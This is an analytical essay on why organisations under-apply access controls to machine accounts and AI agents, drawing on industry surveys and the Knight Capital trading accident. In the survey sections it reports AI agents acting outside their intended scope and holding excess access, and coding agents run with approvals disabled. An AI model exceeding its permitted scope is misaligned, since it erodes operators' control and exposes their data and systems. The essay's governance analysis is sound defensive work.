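# Why organisations under-invest in applying their existing controls to automated systems

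## What the controls are, and what it means to have one without applying it

In information security, a control is a rule, procedure or technical limit that an organisation uses to prevent, detect or stop harmful actions in its systems. Examples include login passwords and the requirement that a colleague approve large payments. Organisations designed many of their controls for employees, who have a manager and a job description and who eventually leave. But programs also act in these systems, where they place trades, copy databases and move customer records between applications. Companies now also run AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, with or without a person approving each step.

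A machine account is an identity that software uses to log in. The industry term is "non-human identity". It may be a service account (an account that exists for a program), an API key (a fixed string of characters that a program presents to another service) or an access token (a digital pass, often with an expiry date). Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that organisations have spent three decades governing people's identities but have failed to extend that discipline to machines.

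If they are right, the failure needs explaining. A company that checks its accountants' access twice a year already has a procedure, a tool and staff who know how to use both, so leaving the billing program out of the check seems to save little. The economics of security and the sociology of organisations both offer reasons why companies do it anyway. We can roughly test those reasons against documented incidents from 2012 to 2026 if we collect the same facts about each: which control existed, where the company stopped applying it, who was responsible, who bore the loss, and what changed afterwards.

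### Seven controls

Most of the relevant controls appear in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The most basic is least privilege, the rule that an account holds only the permissions its task needs. Under this rule, a payroll clerk can read salaries but cannot change the firewall. NIST's wording covers programs as well as people. Permissions pile up as people change jobs and projects end, so organisations add periodic access reviews, in which a responsible person confirms or removes each account's permissions.

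Credential rotation means replacing a password, key or token on a schedule or after a leak, so that the old one stops working. A thief can use a stolen key only until the next rotation. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), a rulebook for companies that handle card data, advises them to consider changing machine-account passwords at least once a year. According to the same guidance, changing them after a disclosure "can be particularly difficult to implement". For example, if a programmer typed the password into eleven scripts, someone has to find all eleven before the old password can be retired.

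Two-person approval requires someone other than the author to approve a change to a live system. NIST describes a general version in which certain commands run only after two authorised people agree. It suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to weigh the risk of delay where safety depends on an immediate response. Separating test from live systems means that the systems engineers experiment on do not share data, accounts or network connections with the systems customers depend on. The PCI Security Standards Council bars real card numbers from test systems unless those systems have the full protection of live ones. It also requires companies to remove test accounts before a system goes live.

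Activity logs record which account did what, and when. They prevent nothing by themselves, but without them nobody can reconstruct an incident. NIST calls for logging every use of a privileged function, such as creating accounts or changing security settings, and for having different staff administer access and auditing. Because logs identify accounts, they don't show which of two programs sharing an account took an action.

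An automatic shut-off halts a system without waiting for a person when a measurable quantity, such as the number of orders a trading program has sent, goes out of bounds. Locking an account after several wrong passwords works in much the same way. NIST notes that these locks are usually temporary because an attacker could otherwise deny service to the rightful user by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. Any automatic shut-off has a similar drawback, since it can stop legitimate work as well as harm.

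### An access review, step by step

Take an invented employee, Dana, who moved from purchasing to accounts payable in March. The review of Dana's account has five steps.

1. An administrator exports a list of everything the account can do.
2. The personnel database supplies the name of a reviewer, usually Dana's manager.
3. The manager goes down the list and decides, line by line, whether the job still calls for each permission. Dana can still create new suppliers, a leftover from purchasing. Someone who can both create a supplier and pay it can pay themselves, so the manager marks that line for removal.
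4. An administrator removes the permission.
5. The manager signs a statement that the remaining access is appropriate, and the company files it for the auditor.

Under the card-payment standard, this must happen at least every six months, and the auditor examines the filed results and interviews the people who produced them. The PCI Security Standards Council gives a stricter schedule as an example, in which direct managers check monthly and senior managers quarterly. Between reviews, departures and transfers also prompt some account checks. NIST says organisations should notify account managers of these events within a set time and align account procedures with departure procedures.

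Another example, also invented, is a machine account called "svc-report-02". An administrator can export its permissions just as easily, if somebody knows the account exists. The problem arises at the second step, because the account has no manager. The engineer who created it may have changed teams or left, and the personnel database doesn't list programs.

If the administrator finds a volunteer to review the account, the volunteer has to judge whether each permission fits the account's purpose, which they may have to guess from its name. Microsoft, whose Entra ID product manages accounts for companies, gives the example of an account that asks for permission to read and write all files. It says the reviewer should find out whether permission to read would be enough. To do that, the reviewer has to know what the program does with the files.

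The volunteer also fears breaking something. If the manager wrongly removes one of Dana's permissions, Dana complains within the hour and gets it back. If the volunteer wrongly removes one of a program's permissions, the program may fail, perhaps at the end of the quarter and perhaps inside another system that nobody connected with the account. People will complain to the volunteer about a failure but probably not about an unnecessary permission left in place, so "keep" is the comfortable answer on every line. An auditor who sees only the signed form may have trouble telling this review from a careful one.

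A machine account has no leaving date either. NIST also recommends disabling accounts that have been inactive for a set period, which catches some abandoned ones, but a forgotten script that runs every night keeps its account active. Permissions can likewise remain after they are needed. *Governance and Lifecycle Management for NHIs at Scale with Microsoft Entra*, an article by the IT integrator WWT, illustrates this with an application that received the right to read mail for a migration and could still open every mailbox in the organisation eighteen months after the migration finished.

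Before a company creates a service account, Microsoft advises it to record the account's owner, purpose, expected permissions, review period and maximum lifetime, with links to the scripts that use it. Each entry answers a question that stalled the review of "svc-report-02". Microsoft's *Govern on-premises service accounts* suggests collecting the entries on the request form, so that nobody gets an account without supplying them. This takes little work for a new account, but a company with thousands of old ones has to investigate them to find the missing details.

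The card-payment standard adds to the difference. It sets a maximum of six months between reviews of employees' accounts, but lets each company set the interval for machine accounts through its own risk analysis. That interval could be shorter than six months, but the standard sets no upper limit. Both requirements became compulsory only after 31 March 2025; until then they were recommended practice. The rule for machine accounts is looser even though the PCI Security Standards Council considers them inherently riskier than user accounts, because they often run with access that people do not normally get. The council also exempts accounts that perform automated functions from multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity to enter the card-data systems. That exemption has an obvious practical basis, since a nightly script has no phone on which to confirm a code. The looser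 review interval is harder to justify on such grounds, and it allows a company to comply in full while reviewing machine accounts less often than employees' accounts.

### How an AI agent gets its permissions

An AI agent starts with no permissions, and how someone grants them determines which of the seven controls the organisation can apply to it.

The tidiest way to apply existing controls to an agent is to give it its own account. An administrator can then limit that account to the agent's task, read its actions separately in the log, and disable it without locking out anyone else. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, recommends this, along with a recorded link from the agent to the person or system operating it. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency announced joint guidance on agents from six national cyber agencies (CISA, 2026). According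 to Enterprise Security Tech, that guidance also recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited privileges.

Using a shared key is quicker. A developer pastes an existing API key into the agent's settings and the agent works that afternoon. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, because it does not identify who is presenting it, and NIST observes that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. They also tend to give access to everything a service offers.

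The agent can also run on an employee's computer under the employee's login. It can then do whatever the employee can do, and the log shows the employee's name. In an access review, the employee's manager may correctly confirm that the employee needs to approve payments. That completes the review of the account, but nobody has asked whether the agent needs to approve payments. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a survey whose sponsor sells access management for machines, reports that agents commonly use borrowed human identities or shared ones.

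Giving an automated system its own account does not settle what the system should be allowed to do. A backup script performs the same operations every night, so an engineer can list them. An agent told to find out why invoices are late may need the mail system, the supplier database, or something nobody thought of. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf. The project was still collecting comments in November 2026, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI).

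Asking a person to approve each new permission is a stopgap, but NIST warns that people who face too many such requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

### Three ways to have a control

"The company already had this control" can mean three different things.

Having a control without applying it can mean that the control is in force elsewhere in the organisation, as when a firm reviews every employee's account but no machine accounts. It can also mean that the organisation installed the control and then switched it off, or never connected it to the system in question. Or it can mean only that the control is standard in the industry and the organisation never built it.

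The claim that organisations under-invest in applying their existing controls fully fits only controls that an organisation uses elsewhere or has installed but left idle. In both cases the organisation has shown that it knows about the control and can operate it, so the open question is why it went no further. A firm that never built the control may just be spending too little on security in general, which is an older and broader problem.

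*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026), written by employees of a security company, describes three developers at an unnamed firm who ran AI coding agents with approval of individual commands turned off, because the prompts interrupted their work. Their computers also held credentials for live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. Both were scratch tables the developers had made shortly before, the deletions were part of the authorised work, and the firm lost no data. This single anonymised case cannot show how common the situation is. The approval step belongs under "installed but switched off". The firm also had no independent check that could distinguish a scratch table from an important one before the deletion ran. If that check was never built, it falls outside the strict claim. One incident can therefore contain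 both kinds of gap, so each control has to be sorted separately.

It is not always clear whether a firm has failed to apply a control or never had it. A firm with a smooth review process for employees still has to find an owner for each machine account before it can review any of them, which is arguably building a new control. A workable test is to treat the control as already in force elsewhere if the firm had the procedure, the tool and the staff, and mainly needed to decide to include these accounts, but not if it would have had to invent the procedure. Some cases will still be arguable for AI agents, where NIST is still asking how least privilege should work.

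Organisations more often apply a control partially than not at all, so it is useful to measure coverage, the share of relevant accounts or systems to which they apply it. A firm that reviews 900 of its 1,000 known accounts has 90% coverage. The figure leaves out accounts nobody knows about, and it counts an account that can read one calendar the same as one that can read every mailbox.

### Three benchmarks for "too little"

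Under-investment means spending less on a control than a stated benchmark requires. The relevant benchmarks are the firm's own interest, society's interest, and the firm's own policy. Low coverage is not in itself under-investment, because some controls cost more than they save.

For the first two, let *c* be the yearly cost of applying a control to a group of accounts, *d* the resulting drop in the yearly chance of an incident, *F* the firm's own loss from an incident, and *E* everyone else's loss, which economists call an externality. Applying the control is in the firm's interest when *d* × *F* is greater than *c*, and in society's interest when *d* × (*F* + *E*) is greater than *c*.

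A firm's interest in applying a control can differ widely from society's. In a hypothetical example, a review of machine accounts costs $20,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a breach from 3% to 1%. A breach would cost the firm $500,000 and its customers $2 million. The firm's expected benefit from the review is $10,000 a year, which is less than the review costs, so skipping it is in the firm's interest. The expected benefit to the firm and its customers together is $50,000, so the firm is under-investing from society's point of view. If a breach would cost the firm $1.5 million, its own expected benefit rises to $30,000, and skipping the review is a mistake even from the firm's point of view. Better information may persuade a firm that misjudges its own interest, but a firm that has judged it correctly needs some reason to care about its customers' losses.

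In practice nobody knows *d* precisely, so the firm's own policy is the easiest benchmark to check. If the policy requires a yearly review of every account and the firm reviews 60% of them, it falls short of its own standard, whatever a breach would cost. Auditors already work this way. The PCI Security Standards Council requires access policies to be "in use" as well as documented, and NIST says that merely restating a control is not a policy or procedure.

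But a policy is a good benchmark only if it sets the right level of control. Some firms promise more than it would be sensible to do, and falling short may do little harm. Others promise very little. For example, the card-payment standard lets a company choose how often to review machine accounts. A company that settles on a long interval in its risk analysis and keeps to it meets its policy in full, but may still be under-investing by both of the other measures.

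## What surveys show about machine accounts and AI agents

Most of the evidence on coverage comes from surveys in which security and IT staff describe their own organisations. Many of the surveys' sponsors sell tools for managing machine accounts and stand to gain from alarming results. A few companies have measured coverage in live systems, which gives better evidence, but only for a few controls.

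### Applying an existing framework to agents

The Cloud Security Alliance asked about coverage most directly, in its survey on borrowed identities (Baron, 2026). It collected 228 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Respondents rated how consistently their organisations apply their access-control framework to AI agents. Only 22% answered "very consistently", while 32% answered "mostly", 18% "somewhat" and 14% "not at all". The remaining 14% were unsure. Because the question was about an existing framework, the answers concern unapplied controls rather than missing ones. However, respondents had to decide for themselves what counts as consistent. Also, 18% worked at organisations with no agents, which may explain some of the "not at all" and "unsure" answers.

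In the same survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require. Most of that group agreed only "somewhat", and a person can agree with a general statement about agents without having checked any agent's permissions, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A third of respondents did not know how often their organisation replaces its agents' credentials, and 9% said rarely or never. But 37% said at least weekly, far more often than the yearly change that the card-payment standard suggests for machine accounts.

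Baron also concludes that no single team owns agents' identity and access. Security teams had the main responsibility at 28% of organisations, engineering at 21%, IT at 19% and identity teams at 9%. The responsible team therefore varies between organisations, but only 9% reported no clear owner.

The results were worse in an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey that asked about individual agents. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Both results can be true because a company can put its security team in charge of agents in general and still have nobody who knows what a particular agent is for. Each team may assume that another one does.

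### Two surveys on rotation that seem to disagree

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed more than 500 professionals, 85% of them in the United States, and published the results in March 2026. Its *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 8% of organisations rotate more than three-quarters of their machine credentials on a 90-day cycle. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reported that the other 92% fail to rotate machine credentials on that cycle, but this figure includes the 15% who didn't know and any organisation that rotates 70% of its credentials that often.

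SANS Institute says 92% of organisations fail to rotate "the majority" of their credentials, but this doesn't fit its other results. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) found that 59% of organisations rotate fewer than half of their credentials each quarter, which is the better figure to quote. Greene also states that sponsors had no role in the survey's design or analysis, so a headline can be inflated without a sponsor's influence.

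The results in Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) look much better. Sophos, a security company, commissioned a survey that asked 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries, "How frequently does your organization undertake the following identity management activities?" About 72% said their organisation rotates or audits machine accounts at least quarterly. Sophos announced that only one in three organisations does this "regularly", because it counted only those that do it at least weekly.

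SANS asked what share of its credentials an organisation rotates, while Sophos asked how often it rotates or audits any, so only the SANS question concerns coverage. A firm that replaces its ten best-known keys every quarter and ignores a thousand others could truthfully answer "fewer than half" to SANS and "quarterly" to Sophos. Infosecurity Magazine reports that firms hold back because they fear new credentials will break service accounts, as in the review of "svc-report-02".

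### Confidence and enforcement

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents. According to TechInformed, all worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Mascellino (2026) reported the results in September in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. Of the respondents, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set agents up with least privilege. At least 61% therefore had some confidence without the control that would justify it.

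Repetition made the contrast look larger. Cequence's announcement described the 94% as "confident", omitting "at least somewhat". *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) then reported the finding about a third of organisations as if it were about a third of agents, though EMA never counted agents.

At 65% of the organisations surveyed, an agent had acted outside its intended scope. This includes 29% that reported a measurable impact and about 36% that caught a near-miss in time. Of all the organisations, 54.5% required every agent to have its own identity and enforced the rule, while 32.2% had the rule but did not enforce it consistently. Respondents in the second group were admitting that they fell short of their own policy, which they had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

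Survey results also depend on who answers. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), which had 2,930 respondents, found that 54% of senior executives believed their organisation was completely effective at continuously enforcing least privilege, while 61% of practitioners disagreed. If practitioners are nearer the truth, a survey of leaders like EMA's may understate the problem, even when its sponsor would profit from overstating it.

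Survey comparisons can also make high confidence look less justified than it is. In Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), 82% of 2,001 IT decision-makers were very confident that they could find the machine accounts with access to live systems, but only 30% checked those accounts' use in real time. These findings may be compatible, because a firm that checks its list of accounts every night would fall outside the 30% and might still have good reason to be confident. Delinea, which sells identity controls, calls the gap a paradox.

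### Sign-off and audit

In an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, seven in ten said their organisations now let AI do things on its own that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports the results with commentary from an executive at Illumio, a security company. These organisations removed a control they already had. Some may have had good reason, if the approvals had become a formality, but 62% also agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

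When asked in general terms, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Auditing every action is a demanding standard, but an investigator needs a record of the action that caused the damage, and a partial log may not contain it.

The November 2026 survey is harder to use. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that more than half said their AI could act without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. But the survey counted robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed clerical steps, as one of five types of AI, and 56% said this type could work that way. Such software is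 largely meant to run without review. The 87% in the title want a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, but 87% also want faster authorisation, so many of them may want less delay as well as more control.

More encouragingly, 68% of organisations in another Cloud Security Alliance survey said they review their agents' permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Mascellino reports that organisations had paused or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots, and that many of those agents still had their credentials and access to live systems, probably because there was no formal process for retiring them.

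### Who answers, and what they count as an agent

The Cloud Security Alliance's figure of 22% comes from 228 people who chose to respond, and they may be unusually worried about agents or unusually well prepared for them. A random sample of that size would give the figure a margin of error of about five percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, but no formula gives its size.

Respondents also disagree about what they are counting. In Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), most respondents counted service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots as "AI identities". Estimates of the number of machine accounts therefore vary. Palo Alto Networks reports 109 per employee, 79 of them AI agents, while the identity-security company Veza found 17 per employee in its customers' data, according to Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push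 identity security into uncharted territory*. Percentages of "agents" or "machine accounts" can't safely be compared across surveys.

Breach statistics can also overstate the effect of missing controls, because many organisations that avoided a given type of breach lack the same controls. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) draws on 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. About one in five reported an attack on its AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls, down from 97% in IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025). But only 40% of all 602 organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, roughly half of the organisations without an AI-related breach also lacked the controls. The difference between 92% and roughly half is still large, although a company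 that has just had such a breach is more likely to judge that its controls were not "proper".

The same caution applies to a survey by Teleport, which sells software for running AI agents securely. Organisations that gave AI too much access had an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that limited it. However, an incident may have led some of the first group to conclude that they had given too much access.

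### The comparison with employees

Fortune (2026), reporting on a survey for the technology company Thales, wrote that automated systems often get fewer controls than human workers. Few surveys include the same question about both. Teleport asked respondents to compare the two directly, and 70% said AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. However, some systems can't be compared this way because they do jobs that no employee ever had, such as answering questions from every department.

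Other comparisons show little difference between people and machines. Respondents to Palo Alto Networks estimated on average that 42% of employees, 40% of machine accounts and 40% of AI agents could reach the organisation's data, and 96% said that people held far more access than their roles required. When Delinea asked which type of identity was hardest to see, 40% chose machine accounts and 36% chose the general workforce. Sophos asked 510 organisations why they had failed to stop an identity attack, and 41% cited weak management of machine accounts, while 39% cited weak management of employees' accounts.

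Veza's data show that controls on people also fail. Help Net Security reports that 78,000 former employees still had working credentials. Of the accounts that the personnel system had marked as inactive, 38% kept live permissions in core business applications. Some of the trouble with machine accounts is therefore due to general weaknesses in access management that affect human accounts too.

### Measurements from live systems

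Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) allows a closer comparison because it uses system records from thousands of the monitoring company's customers. People can log in to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, through single sign-on, a central company login that avoids a separate long-lived password. Automated pipelines that install software can use an equivalent called keyless authentication, which gives them a credential that soon expires. The table shows the share of organisations that used only the safer method.

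| Year | People, single sign-on only | Pipelines, keyless only |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 55% | 37% |
| 2025 | 59% | 45% |
| 2026 | 63% | 54% |

Machines were behind people in every year, but the gap halved from 18 percentage points to 9. The two columns don't cover exactly the same organisations, since the pipeline figures include only users of GitHub Actions, a service for running pipelines. Pipelines that connect to other clouds did worse in 2026, at 22% for Google and 5% for Microsoft's Azure. Datadog has no matching figures for people on those clouds.

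Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Google service accounts with a key more than three years old rose from about 17% to 29%. The share of AWS users with such a key rose from 20% to 30%, though some of those users are people. In Azure, the share fell from about 17% in 2024 to 13%. Organisations may be choosing safer methods for new pipelines while leaving old keys in place, which would fit the fear of breaking something.

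Leaked credentials often keep working for years. GitGuardian, which sells leak detection, finds credentials that programmers have accidentally published on the code-sharing site GitHub and tests whether they still work. In its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 64% of those that were valid in 2022 still worked four years later. Because this figure comes from testing, it doesn't depend on what people remember or are willing to disclose. But many of the credentials belong to hobbyists, so it isn't a rate for businesses.

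These measurements, and EMA's finding that some respondents don't enforce their own identity rule, are the strongest evidence of incomplete coverage. They support the modest claim that many organisations leave machine credentials in place for years and only partly apply their rules for agents. They do not support a sharp contrast between well-controlled employees and uncontrolled machines. They also do not establish whether firms spend too little for their own good or society's, because that depends on costs and losses as well as coverage.

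## Knight Capital's order router, 2012

On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, traded shares by mistake for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Both the loss and the controls that Knight used elsewhere are on record, whereas surveys can't establish how much an unapplied control costs. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

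Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues.

### How the router failed

Knight was updating its router for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders that opened on 1 August. The SEC had approved the scheme only on 3 July. Gandel (*Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*, 2012) noted that the exchange intended the scheme partly to take business from Knight, so the firm had good reason to be ready on the first day.

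The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, but did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

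The 2012 code also reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing it was safe only if every server had the new code. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

If a customer's order for 500 shares reached the eighth server with the flag on, Power Peg sent out child orders and, without the counter to stop it at 500 shares, kept sending them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but this information never reached the router. As a result, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it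 had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

At 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system began sending e-mails to a group of Knight staff. It sent 97 messages, which named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group* reports that once trading began, officials on the exchange floor noticed the strange trades and warned Knight that it was the source.

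Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad update, and at one point they did this on the seven servers where the new code was working. This made things worse, because the flag now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

### Controls that stopped short of the router

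Knight already had checks against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally. All of these came before the router, so they could examine the 212 legitimate parent orders but not the millions of child orders. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight also limited how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but this limit did not apply to orders that, like the 212, arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

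Other groups at Knight had written procedures for developing and installing code, but the firm had none for the router. The SEC does not describe what the other groups' procedures contained, so two-person approval of installations may not have existed anywhere in the firm.

The automatic shut-off is a clearer example of a control that Knight used in one place but not another. According to a footnote in the order, Knight automatically stopped certain strategies of one trading group when their profits or losses went beyond set limits. The firm therefore knew how to build such a control and was willing to accept the interruptions. It had no equivalent for the router, which handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares.

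Knight had also set a $2 million position limit on the 33 Account, a holding account for positions from trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled order. The unwanted shares accumulated there. Over the 45 minutes, Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, a pace that would have taken them past the limit in under a second. The router kept sending orders because Knight had not linked the account to any control that could block them.

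Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening through a monitoring tool called PMON. But PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It also fell behind during heavy trading. Because the 33 Account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight's $2 million limit is an imperfect example of an installed control left idle. Linking it to the router would have taken engineering work, and a hard stop at $2 million on a general holding account might have interrupted normal business. A limit on the whole firm's exposure would have been more practical, but Knight had never set one that could block orders.

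### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had described a similar accident almost two years earlier. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the hypothetical example of a faulty algorithm placing 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the algorithm would place orders worth $720 million. The SEC used the example to justify the Market Access Rule, which covers brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give customers access to them. It wanted the rule to protect other traders and the financial system as well as the brokers.

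The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that reject orders that would take the broker past a pre-set credit or capital threshold, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. A tool such as PMON cannot satisfy these requirements, because it shows positions only after the trades have happened. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls are effective, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Brokers had to comply from 14 July 2011, although the SEC gave them until 30 November for some requirements.

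### Listing controls and evaluating them

Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls with business and technology staff before the July 2011 deadline and concluded that Knight complied. The SEC found that the reviewers had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what might happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

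Listing controls and testing each one cannot reveal a missing control, because a control that does not exist is not on the list. To evaluate controls, a reviewer starts with a system, asks what harm it could do if it failed, and looks for something that would limit the harm. At Knight, the checks upstream of the router worked, the 33 Account had a limit and PMON displayed positions. But a reviewer who asked what would stop the router from filling the same order a thousand times would have found no such control.

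Measuring the coverage of controls requires a complete list of the systems that need them, which Knight did not have. A description that the compliance department drafted in September 2011 left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of the firm's orders. Knight did not add another desk, Lead Market Making, until July 2012. Staff had to spend considerable time correcting this document before they could evaluate any controls.

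In August 2011, Knight adopted written procedures for regular reviews that were supposed to go further than the first assessment. But staff disagreed about whether some of the procedures called for an evaluation of controls or only for confirmation that they existed. One procedure was meant to test whether the controls were reasonable, but it did not cover controls on duplicate orders or on the firm's total exposure, either of which could have limited the damage on 1 August 2012.

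In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with artificial data. On Monday morning the Lead Market Making desk was still using that data to generate price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. In response, it sensibly restricted the desk's quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. The accident also gave Knight a reason to check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders to the market, but it did not do so. Nine months later, Knight's description of its controls still omitted the desk.

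In March 2012 the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, signed the annual certificate. The rule required him to certify that Knight's controls complied with it, but the certificate said only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error, which Joyce had not noticed. He had received a report with similarly misworded sub-certifications from eight senior employees, all of whom believed that Knight complied. He also knew that staff were still revising the description of the controls. Correct wording would have made little practical difference, because all nine signatories relied on reviews that had not considered a router malfunction.

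Responsibility was spread across the firm. Technology staff installed the code, the compliance department compiled the list, a separate supervisory group carried out the regular reviews, and senior business staff approved that group's work. Nobody appears to have had the task of working out how the router could fail. The SEC charged the firm but no individuals.

### Who bore the loss

Knight bore most of the loss itself. According to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, the trading loss was $457.6 million, or $468.1 million with legal and professional costs, compared with pre-tax earnings of $187 million in all of 2011. Knight also wrote down other assets by $143 million and lost some clients. An August 2012 filing by the firm included an auditor's warning of "substantial doubt" that it could continue in business.

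Investors put in $400 million within a week, at what Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012) called a huge cost to existing shareholders. The shares lost about 70% of their value over the year, and in July 2013 Knight merged with the trading firm Getco. Joyce kept his job after the accident. In December 2012 the board extended his contract until the merger and agreed to pay him $7.5 million when it closed, in place of severance. Even when a firm bears its own losses, the people who sign off on its controls may not bear a proportionate share.

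Knight's trades also affected outsiders. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. The SEC found that some other traders got worse prices as a result and others got better ones. The Trade reported that the exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, so Knight was left with most of the unwanted positions. Knight said in its 2 August statement that the errors had not harmed its clients (Knight Capital Group, 2012). Much of Knight's trading loss was a gain for whoever took the other side, so the externality was probably small compared with the firm's own loss.

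Knight's own interest is therefore a suitable benchmark for whether it spent too little. Suppose that having a second technician check every router update would have cost $50,000 a year. With $460 million at stake, the check would have been worth paying for if it lowered the yearly chance of such a loss by at least 1 in 9,200. Knight could not have known the exact figures in advance, but a check this cheap did not need to be very effective to be worthwhile.

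### The problem of hindsight

The calculation is easier once the missing check is known. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the engineer John Allspaw argues that the SEC's order compares Knight's conduct with the rules but does not explain why people acted as they did. Many firms skip procedural steps without having an accident, so finding a skipped step after an accident proves little. Allspaw also objects to the rule's demand for "reasonably designed" controls, because a regulator can judge any control unreasonable once it has failed. He points out that Knight's controls would have counted as adequate under that standard the day before the accident.

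This is a fair criticism of some of the findings. The rule's text does not mention checking software installations or retesting old code. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the findings on these points resemble Regulation SCI, market technology rules that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted. Knight could not easily have learned from the Market Access Rule alone that it needed a second technician to check installations. Allspaw is also right that the order leaves out what the engineers were thinking and what pressures they faced. The order is therefore good evidence of where the controls stopped, but much weaker evidence of why they stopped there.

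The criticism has less force against the findings on capital thresholds and duplicate orders. The text of the rule requires both controls, and Knight lacked them before anything went wrong. Neither control depends on predicting the cause of an accident. Comparing orders in with orders out would have caught the excess even if nobody at Knight had foreseen that a missed server, a reused flag and a displaced counter would combine.

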